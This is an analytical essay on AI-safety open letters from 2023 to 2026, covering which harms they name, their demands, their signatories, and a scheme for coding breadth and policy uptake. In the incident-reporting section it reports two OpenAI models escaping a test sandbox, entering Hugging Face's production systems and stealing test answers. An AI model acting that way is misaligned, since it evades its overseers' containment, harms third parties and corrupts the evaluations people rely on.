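# Broad and narrow AI warnings: which public statements lead to AI safety policy

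## Open letters on AI and the dispute over which harms to name

An open letter is addressed to a particular recipient, usually a company or a government, but is published for anyone to read and can be signed by others. Since 2023 scientists, campaigners and employees of AI companies have used open letters to press for controls on artificial intelligence. Some of these letters are harm-bundling statements, which name several kinds of harm as reasons for action, such as propaganda, job loss, harm to children and loss of human control over AI. Others are narrow statements, which rest on a single kind of harm, such as human extinction. Since the spring of 2023 people have disagreed about which harms such statements should name, and organisers have tried both approaches.

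Seven statements make up most of the record:

- 22 March 2023, the Pause letter: the Future of Life Institute, in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- 30 May 2023, the extinction statement: the Center for AI Safety, in its *Statement on AI Risk*, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
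- 4 June 2024, A Right to Warn: thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.
- 22 September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*: scientists, former heads of state and others urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026.
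- 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*: signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
- 4 March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026): unions, faith groups, and conservative and progressive organisations endorsed 33 principles for AI.
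- 28 July 2026, Pacing the Frontier: more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

### What an open letter can do

An open letter has no legal force, so companies and parliaments can ignore it without penalty. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) points out that the largest technology firms have kept advancing towards artificial general intelligence despite repeated letters from leading scientists.

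An open letter can change what people know about one another's views. The organisers of both the extinction statement and the Statement on Superintelligence gave "common knowledge" as their aim, meaning that many people hold an opinion and each knows that the others hold it. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet for years if colleagues seem unworried, and a legislator may think the subject too eccentric to raise. A public list of respected names makes it easier for both to speak. The effect could be larger still among competing companies. Experts told Nolan that a lab that slows down alone risks ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Evidence that the rivals' own staff want a way to slow down together is therefore useful even before any rule exists.

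A letter can also spread a proposal. Five weeks after Pacing the Frontier appeared, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the labs would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The timing and shared vocabulary suggest that Pacing the Frontier influenced the Assembly's letter, but do not prove it. The Assembly's letter was only a request, and its writers said they did not see it as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

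Signatures need to be interpreted with care. Nine days after the date on the Pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that not every signatory agreed with it completely, and that someone had maliciously added false names before the organisers were ready to publish. The wording can be weak too. Bernoff, a writer who analyses public statements sentence by sentence, called the Pause letter purely symbolic and complained that it described things that should happen without saying who should do them. That criticism is fair for parts of the letter's long list of policies, but less so for its main demand, which specified an actor (all AI labs), an action and a minimum duration. The letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

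### What AI safety policy covers

AI safety policy consists of the laws, official standards and company commitments that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People disagree about what "safety" covers. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) observes that using the word only for extinction risk implies that biased law enforcement software is not a safety issue for the people it affects. A wider sense that includes such harms is more useful for comparing statements, because the same legal instruments can address very different concerns.

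Testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, ideally before release. Supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, for example, want developers to test whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts before releasing them to the public. In an audit, an independent party checks whether a developer's safety measures match its claims. The Pause letter's organisers wanted outside experts to rigorously audit a shared set of safety protocols.

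Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority when its system has caused or nearly caused harm. A case from July 2026 shows why legislators might want such a requirement. Two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, and had already contacted law enforcement.

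Liability rules determine who is responsible for harm after it occurs. The Declaration's supporters want developers and deployers to be legally liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and executives to face criminal penalties in the most serious cases. The most far-reaching measures limit development itself by pausing training, banning a class of systems, or agreeing to slow the pace of progress.

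The case for such limits depends heavily on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The case for testing, audits and liability does not depend on it in the same way, and many people who think extinction by AI is a fantasy want all three.

### The dispute of 2023

The dispute involves two research communities, AI safety and AI ethics, which both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). AI safety began with alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and drew on philosophical work about extinction. AI ethics came out of older studies of technology and society, and gained momentum when algorithms already in use began to cause documented harms.

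The Pause letter brought the two into open conflict, partly because its organisers cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in a footnote to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper about the dangers of ever larger language models, all objected. Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, with about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer (*That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

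On 31 March the four published a joint reply. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarks to help people tell real from synthetic media, a measure they had proposed in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, in a passage that Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

In an extract that Axbom (2023) reproduced, they argued that talk of powerful digital minds inflates what automated systems can do and leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text. People then, on this argument, trust the output too readily and hold the machine responsible instead of its builders. They tied this way of talking to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great moral weight to the far future. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from DAIR, the research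 institute that Gebru founded, says in its summary that the harms are "real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, added that the letter overlooked the market power of Google and Microsoft, the threat to creative workers and the companies' exaggerated claims about their products. She also argued that talk of long-term risk draws attention away from the regulation people need now.

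Of the four central questions in the Pause letter, one concerns propaganda and another the automation of jobs, so the charge that it ignored present harms is not quite accurate. The objection makes more sense as a complaint about emphasis and blame. The question "Should we let machines flood our information channels" treats propaganda as something machines do, while the Stochastic Parrots response called for attention to the companies that deploy them. Including present harms did not win over the people who study them, which matters for anyone drafting a statement that bundles different harms together.

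The extinction statement, released two months later, by contrast named only one AI harm. In a preamble, the Center for AI Safety granted that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", but its staff thought people still found the most severe risks hard to voice. The implied argument seems to be that a longer list would not have solved this, since signatories could always claim to have signed for the other items. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave a more practical reason for keeping it short, reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). He said that in a longer statement the core message can get lost and people may object to small details.

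The signatures gave Hendrycks some support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed the extinction statement, although Altman had criticised the Pause letter for lacking technical nuance about where to pause. Meyer argued that signing committed these executives to nothing, since the statement contained no demands. The evidence cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because the organisers had removed the other harms and the demand for a pause at the same time. Bender still objected, writing that people should worry about the real harms corporations were doing in the name of AI and not about Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films.

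Some of the disagreement is about facts, and Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to one estimate, the probability that people will build autonomous systems they cannot control. The safety camp expects this to happen eventually if the technology keeps developing, while the ethics camp considers the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. Each camp's views on urgency, funding and the other side's good faith follow from its estimate. The camps also differ in values. The safety camp tends to prioritize protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics camp tends to prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues warn that both portraits are stereotypes, and they find that the camps support many of the same policies. The topics that Mitchell (2024) put to a US Senate subcommittee in *Oversight of AI* support this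 finding. They were rigorous evaluation of models and systems, due diligence by developers, and transparency, all of which are compatible with the audits and oversight in the letter she had rejected.

Organisers soon tried to join the two agendas. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter on "both present harms and emerging threats" with three proposals for US policy, according to the institute's own list, *FLI Open Letters*. Later statements that covered both kinds of harm drew in some people from the critics' side. Kate Crawford signed the Red Lines call, and Meredith Whittaker, with whom she founded the AI Now Institute, signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Two signatures are weak evidence that the sides have reconciled, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, still describe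 a divide that increasingly shapes which risks governments and firms prioritise and which they sideline. They recommend that the two fields work together on problems they share. Kasirzadeh had signed the extinction statement in 2023.

### Harms, demands and commitments

Drafters can choose a statement's demands, meaning what it asks someone to do, separately from the harms it names. A Right to Warn, an open letter from AI company employees, lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality to extinction, but all four of its demands concern how companies treat staff who speak up. The extinction statement names one harm and makes no demands.

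Pacing the Frontier makes a single request and describes the danger rather cautiously. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on AI policy, judged that its drafters had said about as much as they could without losing signatures. They left the full scope of the threat unstated, which let people sign if they wanted the tools but held no particular view of the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply Zvi printed, thought the extra signatures did not justify the vagueness. He argued that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer to this year's security lapses or to the replacement of humanity, and that readers would probably assume the milder meaning.

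People write open letters on AI to get a government or company to make a commitment specific enough for outsiders to check whether it was kept. Does naming more harms make such a commitment more or less likely, and for which kinds of commitment?

A longer list may give a teachers' union, a church and an actors' guild each its own reason to sign and then to lobby. But it may also give every reader something to object to, as Hendrycks feared, and let a government choose the easiest item. A legislature that requires labels on AI-generated content has acted on one of the Declaration's 33 principles without addressing superintelligence. A broad statement might therefore help to pass a labelling law without helping to pass a limit on development, and might even reduce the pressure for one. A count that treated both outcomes as "policy" would miss this difference.

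Different demands also need agreement from different people. Company leaders can promise on their own authority not to punish critics among their staff. Rules on testing or liability need a legislative majority, and an international prohibition needs the consent of rival states. The Red Lines call combined a wide list of harms, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, with a demand that its organisers describe as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. It set a deadline but left the specific red lines for scientists and diplomats to define.

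## Measuring how broad a statement is and how far it got

People call an AI statement "broad" when it names many harms, when it makes many demands, or when its signatories would not normally agree with one another. Statements are often broad in one of these ways and narrow in another. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* names a wide range of harms, but its demands concern staff who speak up, and its signatories had all worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The extinction statement names one AI harm, yet climate scientists, a former UN disarmament chief and the heads of rival AI labs signed it. The claim that broad statements work better could therefore mean any of three things, and each would need its own evidence.

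Archivists of AI policy already separate some of this information. AGORA's archive entry *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers an earlier statement by international scientists, lists the main addressee (governments) separately from the risks and governance strategies. It also gives 11 March 2024 as the date the statement was both proposed and enacted, although scientists have no power to enact policy. Categories designed for laws do not show how far a statement got, so uptake needs a separate scale.

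### A coding procedure

Coding should start from the words people signed, because the material around a statement can differ from it a good deal. The signed extinction statement is 22 words long. Its preamble, which mentions other risks, is more than twice that length, as DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Dan Hendrycks also named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks. A coder who worked from the press release would classify the extinction statement, the best-known narrow statement, as one that bundles several harms.

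The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite problem, because its signed sentence names no harms. A context paragraph above the sentence lists them. Signatories presumably read both, so it seems reasonable to code the paragraph too, as long as the coder notes where the harms came from.

The next step is to list the harms. A workable rule is to count two harms separately if a sensible reader could fear one and dismiss the other. Mass unemployment and engineered pandemics clearly count as two. Loss of control and extinction are a closer case, but they also count as two because people could lose control of their future and survive. Dangers that serve only as a comparison do not count, though a keyword search would include them. The extinction statement mentions pandemics to show how serious the risk from AI is, while the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mentions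 engineered pandemics as something AI could make more likely.

The coder then lists each demand with its addressee, the action and any deadline, and decides whether an outsider could check that the addressee had complied. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016), a study of 18,743 campaign promises in 12 countries, counted a statement as a pledge only if it committed a party to one specific action or outcome that researchers could clearly determine had happened or not. Soft phrasing such as "we favor" passes if a definite measure follows, but "We support fair treatment for all" fails because it names no such measure. Only the testability requirement carries over to open letters, because their signatories usually want someone else to act, whereas parties promise to act themselves.

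The coder measures coalition breadth from the signature list, not the text. For each signatory, the coder records profession, politics where these are public, and what the person stands to gain or lose from the demand. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) work in the same industry but for competing companies. This makes the list unusual, and a coder who recorded only profession would miss it.

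### The seven statements coded

The table applies these rules to the harms and demands of the seven statements.

| Statement | Harms named | Demands | Addressee | Could an outsider check fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Propaganda, job loss, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | One headline demand: a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Also a fallback moratorium, shared safety protocols, redirected research and seven governance measures | AI labs; governments if the labs do not act; developers and policymakers for the governance measures | Mostly, for the pause: it has an actor and a minimum length, but no measure of "more powerful". Mixed for the rest |
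| Extinction statement | Extinction | No particular measure, only that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" | None | No |
| *A Right to Warn* | Entrenched inequality, manipulation and misinformation, loss of control, extinction | Four principles on criticism and whistleblowing | AI companies | Yes for contract terms and reporting channels; no for a "culture of open criticism" |
| Red Lines call | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, security threats, mass unemployment, human rights violations, loss of control | One: an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | Yes for the agreement and its date; no for "robust" enforcement |
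| Statement on Superintelligence | None in the signed sentence. In the context paragraph: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost liberties and dignity, loss of control, national security risks, extinction | One: a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it | None | Yes for the existence of a prohibition; no for the conditions, which have no thresholds |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration | In the preamble: replacement of people at work and in relationships, concentrated power, and threats to security, prosperity, liberty, privacy, democracy, family, faith and community | 33 principles in five groups | Mixed: companies, their executives and, by implication, lawmakers; often none | Mixed: about 13 yes, 13 no, 7 arguable |
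| *Pacing the Frontier* | AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it | One: support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | US government | Weakly: "support" has no minimum |

Harms and demands need separate columns because a statement's main demand may not address every harm it raises. The Future of Life Institute's Pause letter called for a pause in training larger models, which would not have stopped anyone from using GPT-4 to write propaganda or replace staff, the subjects of two of the letter's four questions. The letter addresses those two harms near the end, where it calls for watermarking systems and for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

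Hendrycks's argument for a short statement covered policy demands as well as harms. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed about specific risks, or about how to prevent them, could all sign. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," Hendrycks said. The drawback is that no government could show that it had complied, or be caught failing to.

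*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is close to the menu Hendrycks wanted to avoid. Its 33 principles are grouped under human control, concentration of power, protection of human experience, personal liberty and company accountability. Roughly 13 pass the test that Thomson and colleagues used, including labels on AI-generated content, a working off-switch, no legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for some executives. Another 13 clearly fail, such as the principle that AI development should "prioritize solving real problems". Whether the rest pass depends on how a legislature defines words like "addiction". The group on concentration of power does worst, since only its principle against exempting AI corporations from oversight or bailing them out clearly passes. A second coder would probably classify several principles differently. The signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the principles,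 so a signature is weak evidence that someone supports any particular one.

The Statement on Superintelligence makes a single demand, but people can read it in more than one way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a Future of Life Institute press release). A strict licensing law might satisfy the demand as Russell reads it, but only a prohibition would satisfy the plain wording. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's context paragraph describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release has "most", so a system could meet the second definition without meeting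 the first.

*Pacing the Frontier* is addressed specifically to the US government, but it asks for something vague, which is support for an international effort. A small research grant or a speech at a summit could count as support. It also asks for tools for slowing AI development rather than a slowdown, so the government could meet the request in full while development continued at the same speed. *A Right to Warn* is less ambitious and much easier to check, because an employee can read an exit agreement and see whether it forbids criticism of the company. Its signatories also accept that staff should first use an anonymous reporting process once an adequate one exists.

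### The effective number of harms

A plain count treats a harm that gets a paragraph the same as one that gets two words. One correction is to weight each harm by the share of text it takes up. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the harm-related text that each harm receives, then

effective number of harms = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Suppose a statement gives 0.5 of its harm text to loss of control, 0.3 to jobs and 0.2 to propaganda. The squares of these shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so the statement scores 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. The score is a little below 3 because the statement gives more text to loss of control than to the other two harms. Three equal shares would score 3, and a statement about a single harm scores 1.

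Political scientists use the same formula to count parties. Greene and Bevan (2013) explain in *How Many Parties?* that the sum of squares is the probability that two randomly picked parties are of the same type. Here, 0.38 is the chance that two randomly picked words from the harm text are about the same harm. *Competing on the issues* (2015) extended the idea of an effective number to topics and scored the range of issues in 1,662 election manifestos from 24 countries.

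Greene and Bevan also point out a weakness, which is that squaring almost erases rare categories. A statement that spends 90 percent of its harm text on loss of control and one percent on each of ten other harms scores about 1.2, nearly the same as a statement about loss of control alone. That may be about right for a reader's overall impression, but for a children's charity deciding whether to sign, the one percent about children could be the only part that matters. An alternative formula based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the text is spread, gives small shares more weight and scores the same statement at about 1.7. It is sensible to report the plain count next to either figure.

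These shares are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and real texts are harder to divide into separate harms. The four questions in the Pause letter contain 46 words: 12 about propaganda, 11 about jobs, 14 about nonhuman minds that might replace us and 9 about loss of control. A coder who keeps all four apart gets an effective number of 3.9. Another coder could argue that being replaced by nonhuman minds is what losing control would look like, and merge the last two questions into one harm with 23 words, which gives 2.7. Both coders follow the rule that two harms are separate if a sensible reader could fear one and dismiss the other, but they disagree about whether a sensible reader could do so here.

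A single decision can change this number by more than one point, which is a good reason to use two coders and not to rank statements by small differences. Researchers have often used only one coder. According to *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, nearly every manifesto in the main international collection was coded only once, by one person.

The same caution applies to demands. In the study by Thomson and colleagues, nine researchers independently read part of a Canadian party's manifesto. At least one of them identified a pledge in 99 places, and the average pair agreed on 74 percent of these. *Narrow but underdetermined*, an article on the study of election promises, raises problems with identifying pledges even under a narrow definition that accepts only verifiable commitments. In the Thomson study, agreement was higher, at 93 percent, when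 seven researchers judged whether governments had kept a sample of 40 pledges. But they all worked from the same evidence, which the specialist on each country had collected. Someone tracing the uptake of an AI statement has to find the evidence first, and two people may well find different evidence.

### Five levels of uptake

Uptake is any traceable use of a statement by policymakers, and it can be slight or substantial. Five levels are enough to separate the main cases:

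1. Mention: a policymaker refers to the statement in a speech, hearing or official document.
2. Quotation: a policymaker repeats words from the statement and attributes them to it.
3. Borrowed wording: an official text contains a distinctive phrase from the statement, with or without credit.
4. Demand placed in a bill or official proposal: a legislator, ministry or international body formally proposes what the signatories wanted.
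5. Commitment in force: a government or company has adopted the measure, it now applies, and outsiders can check whether it is kept.

A statement can skip levels. Legislators sometimes adopt an idea without mentioning where they found it, and a much-quoted statement may never get into a bill. Coders should therefore record every level a statement reached, with a date and a document for each.

Dates matter because campaigns tend to overstate their influence. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launched in September 2025, and its account of what has happened since then lists Pope Francis among leaders who have voiced support for binding guardrails, although he died in April 2025. The same account describes six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than twenty. This work is real, but it is the campaign's own activity and doesn't reach any of the five levels until an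 official uses the call in some way.

Wording counts as borrowed only if the phrase was not already in general use. "Red lines" does not qualify on its own, since the scientists' statement in the AGORA archive used it for AI in March 2024. "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", the term in the New York State Assembly's letter to the AI labs, is a better candidate, because "pacing" was an unusual word for this idea before *Pacing the Frontier*. The Assembly's letter would still stay at the third level, because both the demand and the addressee had changed. *Pacing the Frontier* called on the US government to support an international effort, while the Assembly wanted companies to negotiate among themselves.

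To decide whether a bill contains a statement's demand, coders can adapt another rule from Thomson and colleagues, who treated two parties' pledges as similar if keeping one would at least partly fulfil the other. By this rule, a promise to cut a tax from 20 to 15 percent is similar to a promise to cut it to 17.5. A bill for a three-month pause in training would count as partial uptake of the Pause letter's headline demand. A bill that made labs report their largest training runs would not count towards that demand, but it would match the letter's separate measure on tracking highly capable systems. For the Declaration, coders have to record which of the 33 principles a bill contains, because "level four" alone could refer to chatbot labels or to a ban on superintelligence.

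Some demands are already met when a statement appears, and these can make a campaign look more successful than it was. The organisers' examples of possible red lines include a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, which, they note, the United States and China had already agreed to in principle. If a later treaty repeated that promise, it would be a mistake to credit the call with a new commitment. Thomson and colleagues had a similar problem with pledges to leave things as they were. Governing parties at least partly kept 89 percent of those pledges, compared with 59 percent of their pledges overall, and the researchers excluded pledges of this kind from their main analysis.

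The fifth level records only that a commitment exists, whether or not the statement caused it. Legislators may have been drafting the same measure for months before anyone signed the statement. If a commitment matches the statement in substance but no document connects the two, a coder should still record it, but label it a match without a trace so that nobody later mistakes it for uptake.

### A long list of harms behind one request

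The Red Lines call is a good test of the scheme because it combines a long list of harms with a single request. It names seven harms, so by a plain count it is one of the broader statements, but its effective number depends heavily on what a coder includes. Six of the harms appear in one sentence, in phrases that total 21 words, and those phrases alone give an effective number of 5.0. The seventh harm, loss of human control, has two full sentences totaling 56 words. If the coder includes these, the effective number falls to 1.8. A reader could reasonably describe the call as a list of many dangers or as a warning about loss of control that also lists other dangers.

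Part of this drop comes from grammar, since a list item takes fewer words than a complete sentence. But the organisers chose which harm to explain and which ones only to name, and that choice probably reflects their priorities. It is best to record all three figures (7, 5.0 and 1.8), with a note on how the coder reached each one, because a single score would hide the difference between the harm the text explains and those it only names.

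The demand is simpler to code because an outsider can check whether governments have reached an agreement by the deadline. Enforcement is harder to judge, and the signed text again differs from the publicity. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), warns of what will happen without "binding" international rules. The signed call includes "robust enforcement mechanisms" but doesn't mention binding rules. A voluntary agreement with strong inspections might therefore satisfy the call but not the press release.

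The connection between the harms and the request is harder to measure with this scheme. The organisers offer ten examples of red lines, from autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to AI systems that copy themselves, but do not endorse specific ones. They report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop. Mass unemployment appears in the signed text but not in the examples or the six areas. It may have given some people a reason to sign, but nothing the organisers have proposed so far would reduce it. The Pause letter, by contrast, at least pairs job loss with a relevant proposal, institutions for coping with economic disruption.

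Coders therefore also need to record, for each harm, whether any demand in the statement would reduce it if the addressee complied. For the Red Lines call, they have to wait for an agreement, because the signed text does not specify how many red lines there should be or which harms they should cover. If governments agreed only to bar AI systems from commanding lethal weapons, a coder would record a commitment in force on the call's one demand, but also that it did not reduce mass unemployment, disinformation or engineered pandemics.

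## Who signs, and what their signatures show

A lawmaker who receives an open letter on AI can rarely check its technical claims and will probably look first at who signed it. A signature can influence the lawmaker because the signatory knows the subject, takes some risk by signing, or can mobilise voters or money. Few people meet all three conditions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who signed the extinction statement, knows how neural networks learn but has no members to mobilise. Randi Weingarten, who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, leads the American Federation of Teachers and can have the union lobby, but she is not an expert on whether an AI system could escape human control.

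Risk to the signer is the hardest of these to judge from a list. A signature is good evidence of belief if someone without the belief would have refused to sign. An engineer who publicly criticises an employer may lose a job, so the engineer's signature gives a lawmaker stronger evidence of belief than that of a chief executive who endorses a sentence with no demand in it. Signing can also put a person's reputation at risk. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Hendrycks described the extinction statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, in a field where people wrongly thought only a handful had such fears. The risk to reputation fell once hundreds of respected people had signed, so a signature on a similar statement today is weaker evidence of conviction than one from May 2023.

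### Why people signed the Pause letter

A list of names also doesn't show why people signed. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked signatories of the Pause letter for their reasons for a university course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses, along with nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions (about one in four) and interviewed 21 signatories. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

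The students requested half-hour interviews and offered two questionnaires to people who didn't have time for one. The longer questionnaire had 20 questions, including open ones about why the person signed, what outcome they wanted and what made them nervous about AI. In others, respondents rated statements from 1 to 5, such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen" and one saying that the letter reflected their own thoughts.

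Existential risk motivated only "a few" of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec heard from, while "many" were far more preoccupied with present problems. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. The researchers report this split in words, not counts, and none of their rated statements mentioned extinction, so their results don't support a percentage. Most interviewees raised job displacement. Several talked about misinformation, fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots or the power of a few companies, and very few brought up the environment. By contrast, James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build systems more powerful than GPT-4.

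All the interviewees agreed with the letter to some extent, but few said they had signed because they agreed with most of it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons were wrong, but knew that the main signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Almost none of the interviewees had much hope of a six-month pause.

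The early signatories signed mainly to get the attention of the public or of regulators. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The signatories shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not be fully trusted with it. A legislator could reasonably have read their signatures as support for some kind of regulation, but not for the specific measure in the letter's headline.

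These results come from people who were willing to discuss their signatures with students, and the Future of Life Institute had personally approached hundreds of top researchers and industry figures before publication. The respondents may differ a good deal from the tens of thousands who signed later. Struckman and Kupiec also did not ask the question that matters most to a drafter, which is whether signatories like Vardi, who cared about the present-day harms in the letter, would have refused to sign one about loss of control alone. A few might well have signed it, given how little of the actual letter some of them accepted.

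### Three rosters compared

| | Extinction statement | Pro-Human AI Declaration | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | One | Many | One |
| Signatories | More than 350 people at release | 908 people and 313 organisations | 1,134 people on the first day; 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |
| Intended signatories | AI experts and public figures | Organisations and prominent individuals | Employees of frontier AI companies |
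| Senior people from AI companies | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Left out of the founding meeting; Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed | Head of Anthropic; chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta |
| Unions and faith groups | None among the first 50 names | Teachers' and actors' unions, Congress of Christian Leaders | None, since only company staff could sign |

The totals are not comparable, because a union with many thousands of members counts as one organisation and a junior engineer counts as one person.

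The extinction statement's main strength was its signatories' expertise. Roose, in The New York Times, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among them. The Center for AI Safety publicized their credentials, pointing to Turing Award winners, people who wrote standard textbooks, and the scientists behind AlphaGo and the GPT models. It confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, which the false names on the Pause letter had shown to be necessary. Of the first 50 people on the center's list, 20 worked at companies that develop AI, including seven at Google and five at OpenAI. Several others taught at Chinese universities. The statement had little political reach, as those 50 include one member of the US Congress, Ted Lieu, and no trade union or church leader.

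The organisers deliberately gave the Declaration the opposite profile. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026, The Verge) reports that about 90 people met in a New Orleans Marriott without knowing who else the Future of Life Institute had invited. The article places the meeting in early January, but the organisers' page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* gives 26 to 28 January 2026. The page has biographies of people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Attendance did not commit any of these organisations to the text.

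Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, called this "a very deliberate design choice" and told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate such events because of their size and funding. The rule seems to have applied only to the large developers, since the biographies include the heads of two smaller AI firms, Conjecture and Servitium AI. In 2017, by contrast, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the institute's earlier principles for AI research.

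Every position in the Declaration won approval from at least 94 percent of the attendees, who included both Bernie Sanders supporters and allies of Steve Bannon. That much agreement across such a political range is impressive, but less so because the organisers chose the guests, about one in eight of the people listed on the page worked for the institute, and many of the principles are so general that few people would vote against them.

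Later signatories include Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) also lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Weingarten, who could not attend but helped with the drafting, told Nguyen that her union could have pushed for child safety alone but could put only limited pressure on lawmakers. She said that several unions, together with religious groups and some political opponents, would make lawmakers nervous. The institute supported the launch with $8 million of advertising aimed at voters in five states. As a charity, however, it cannot campaign for or against candidates, so pressure on legislators who ignored the Declaration would have to come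 more from the signatories than from the institute.

People with direct knowledge of the newest systems signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures after the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August, according to the software blogger Simon Willison. The signers included Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist). Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among such bitter rivals was a warning people should heed.

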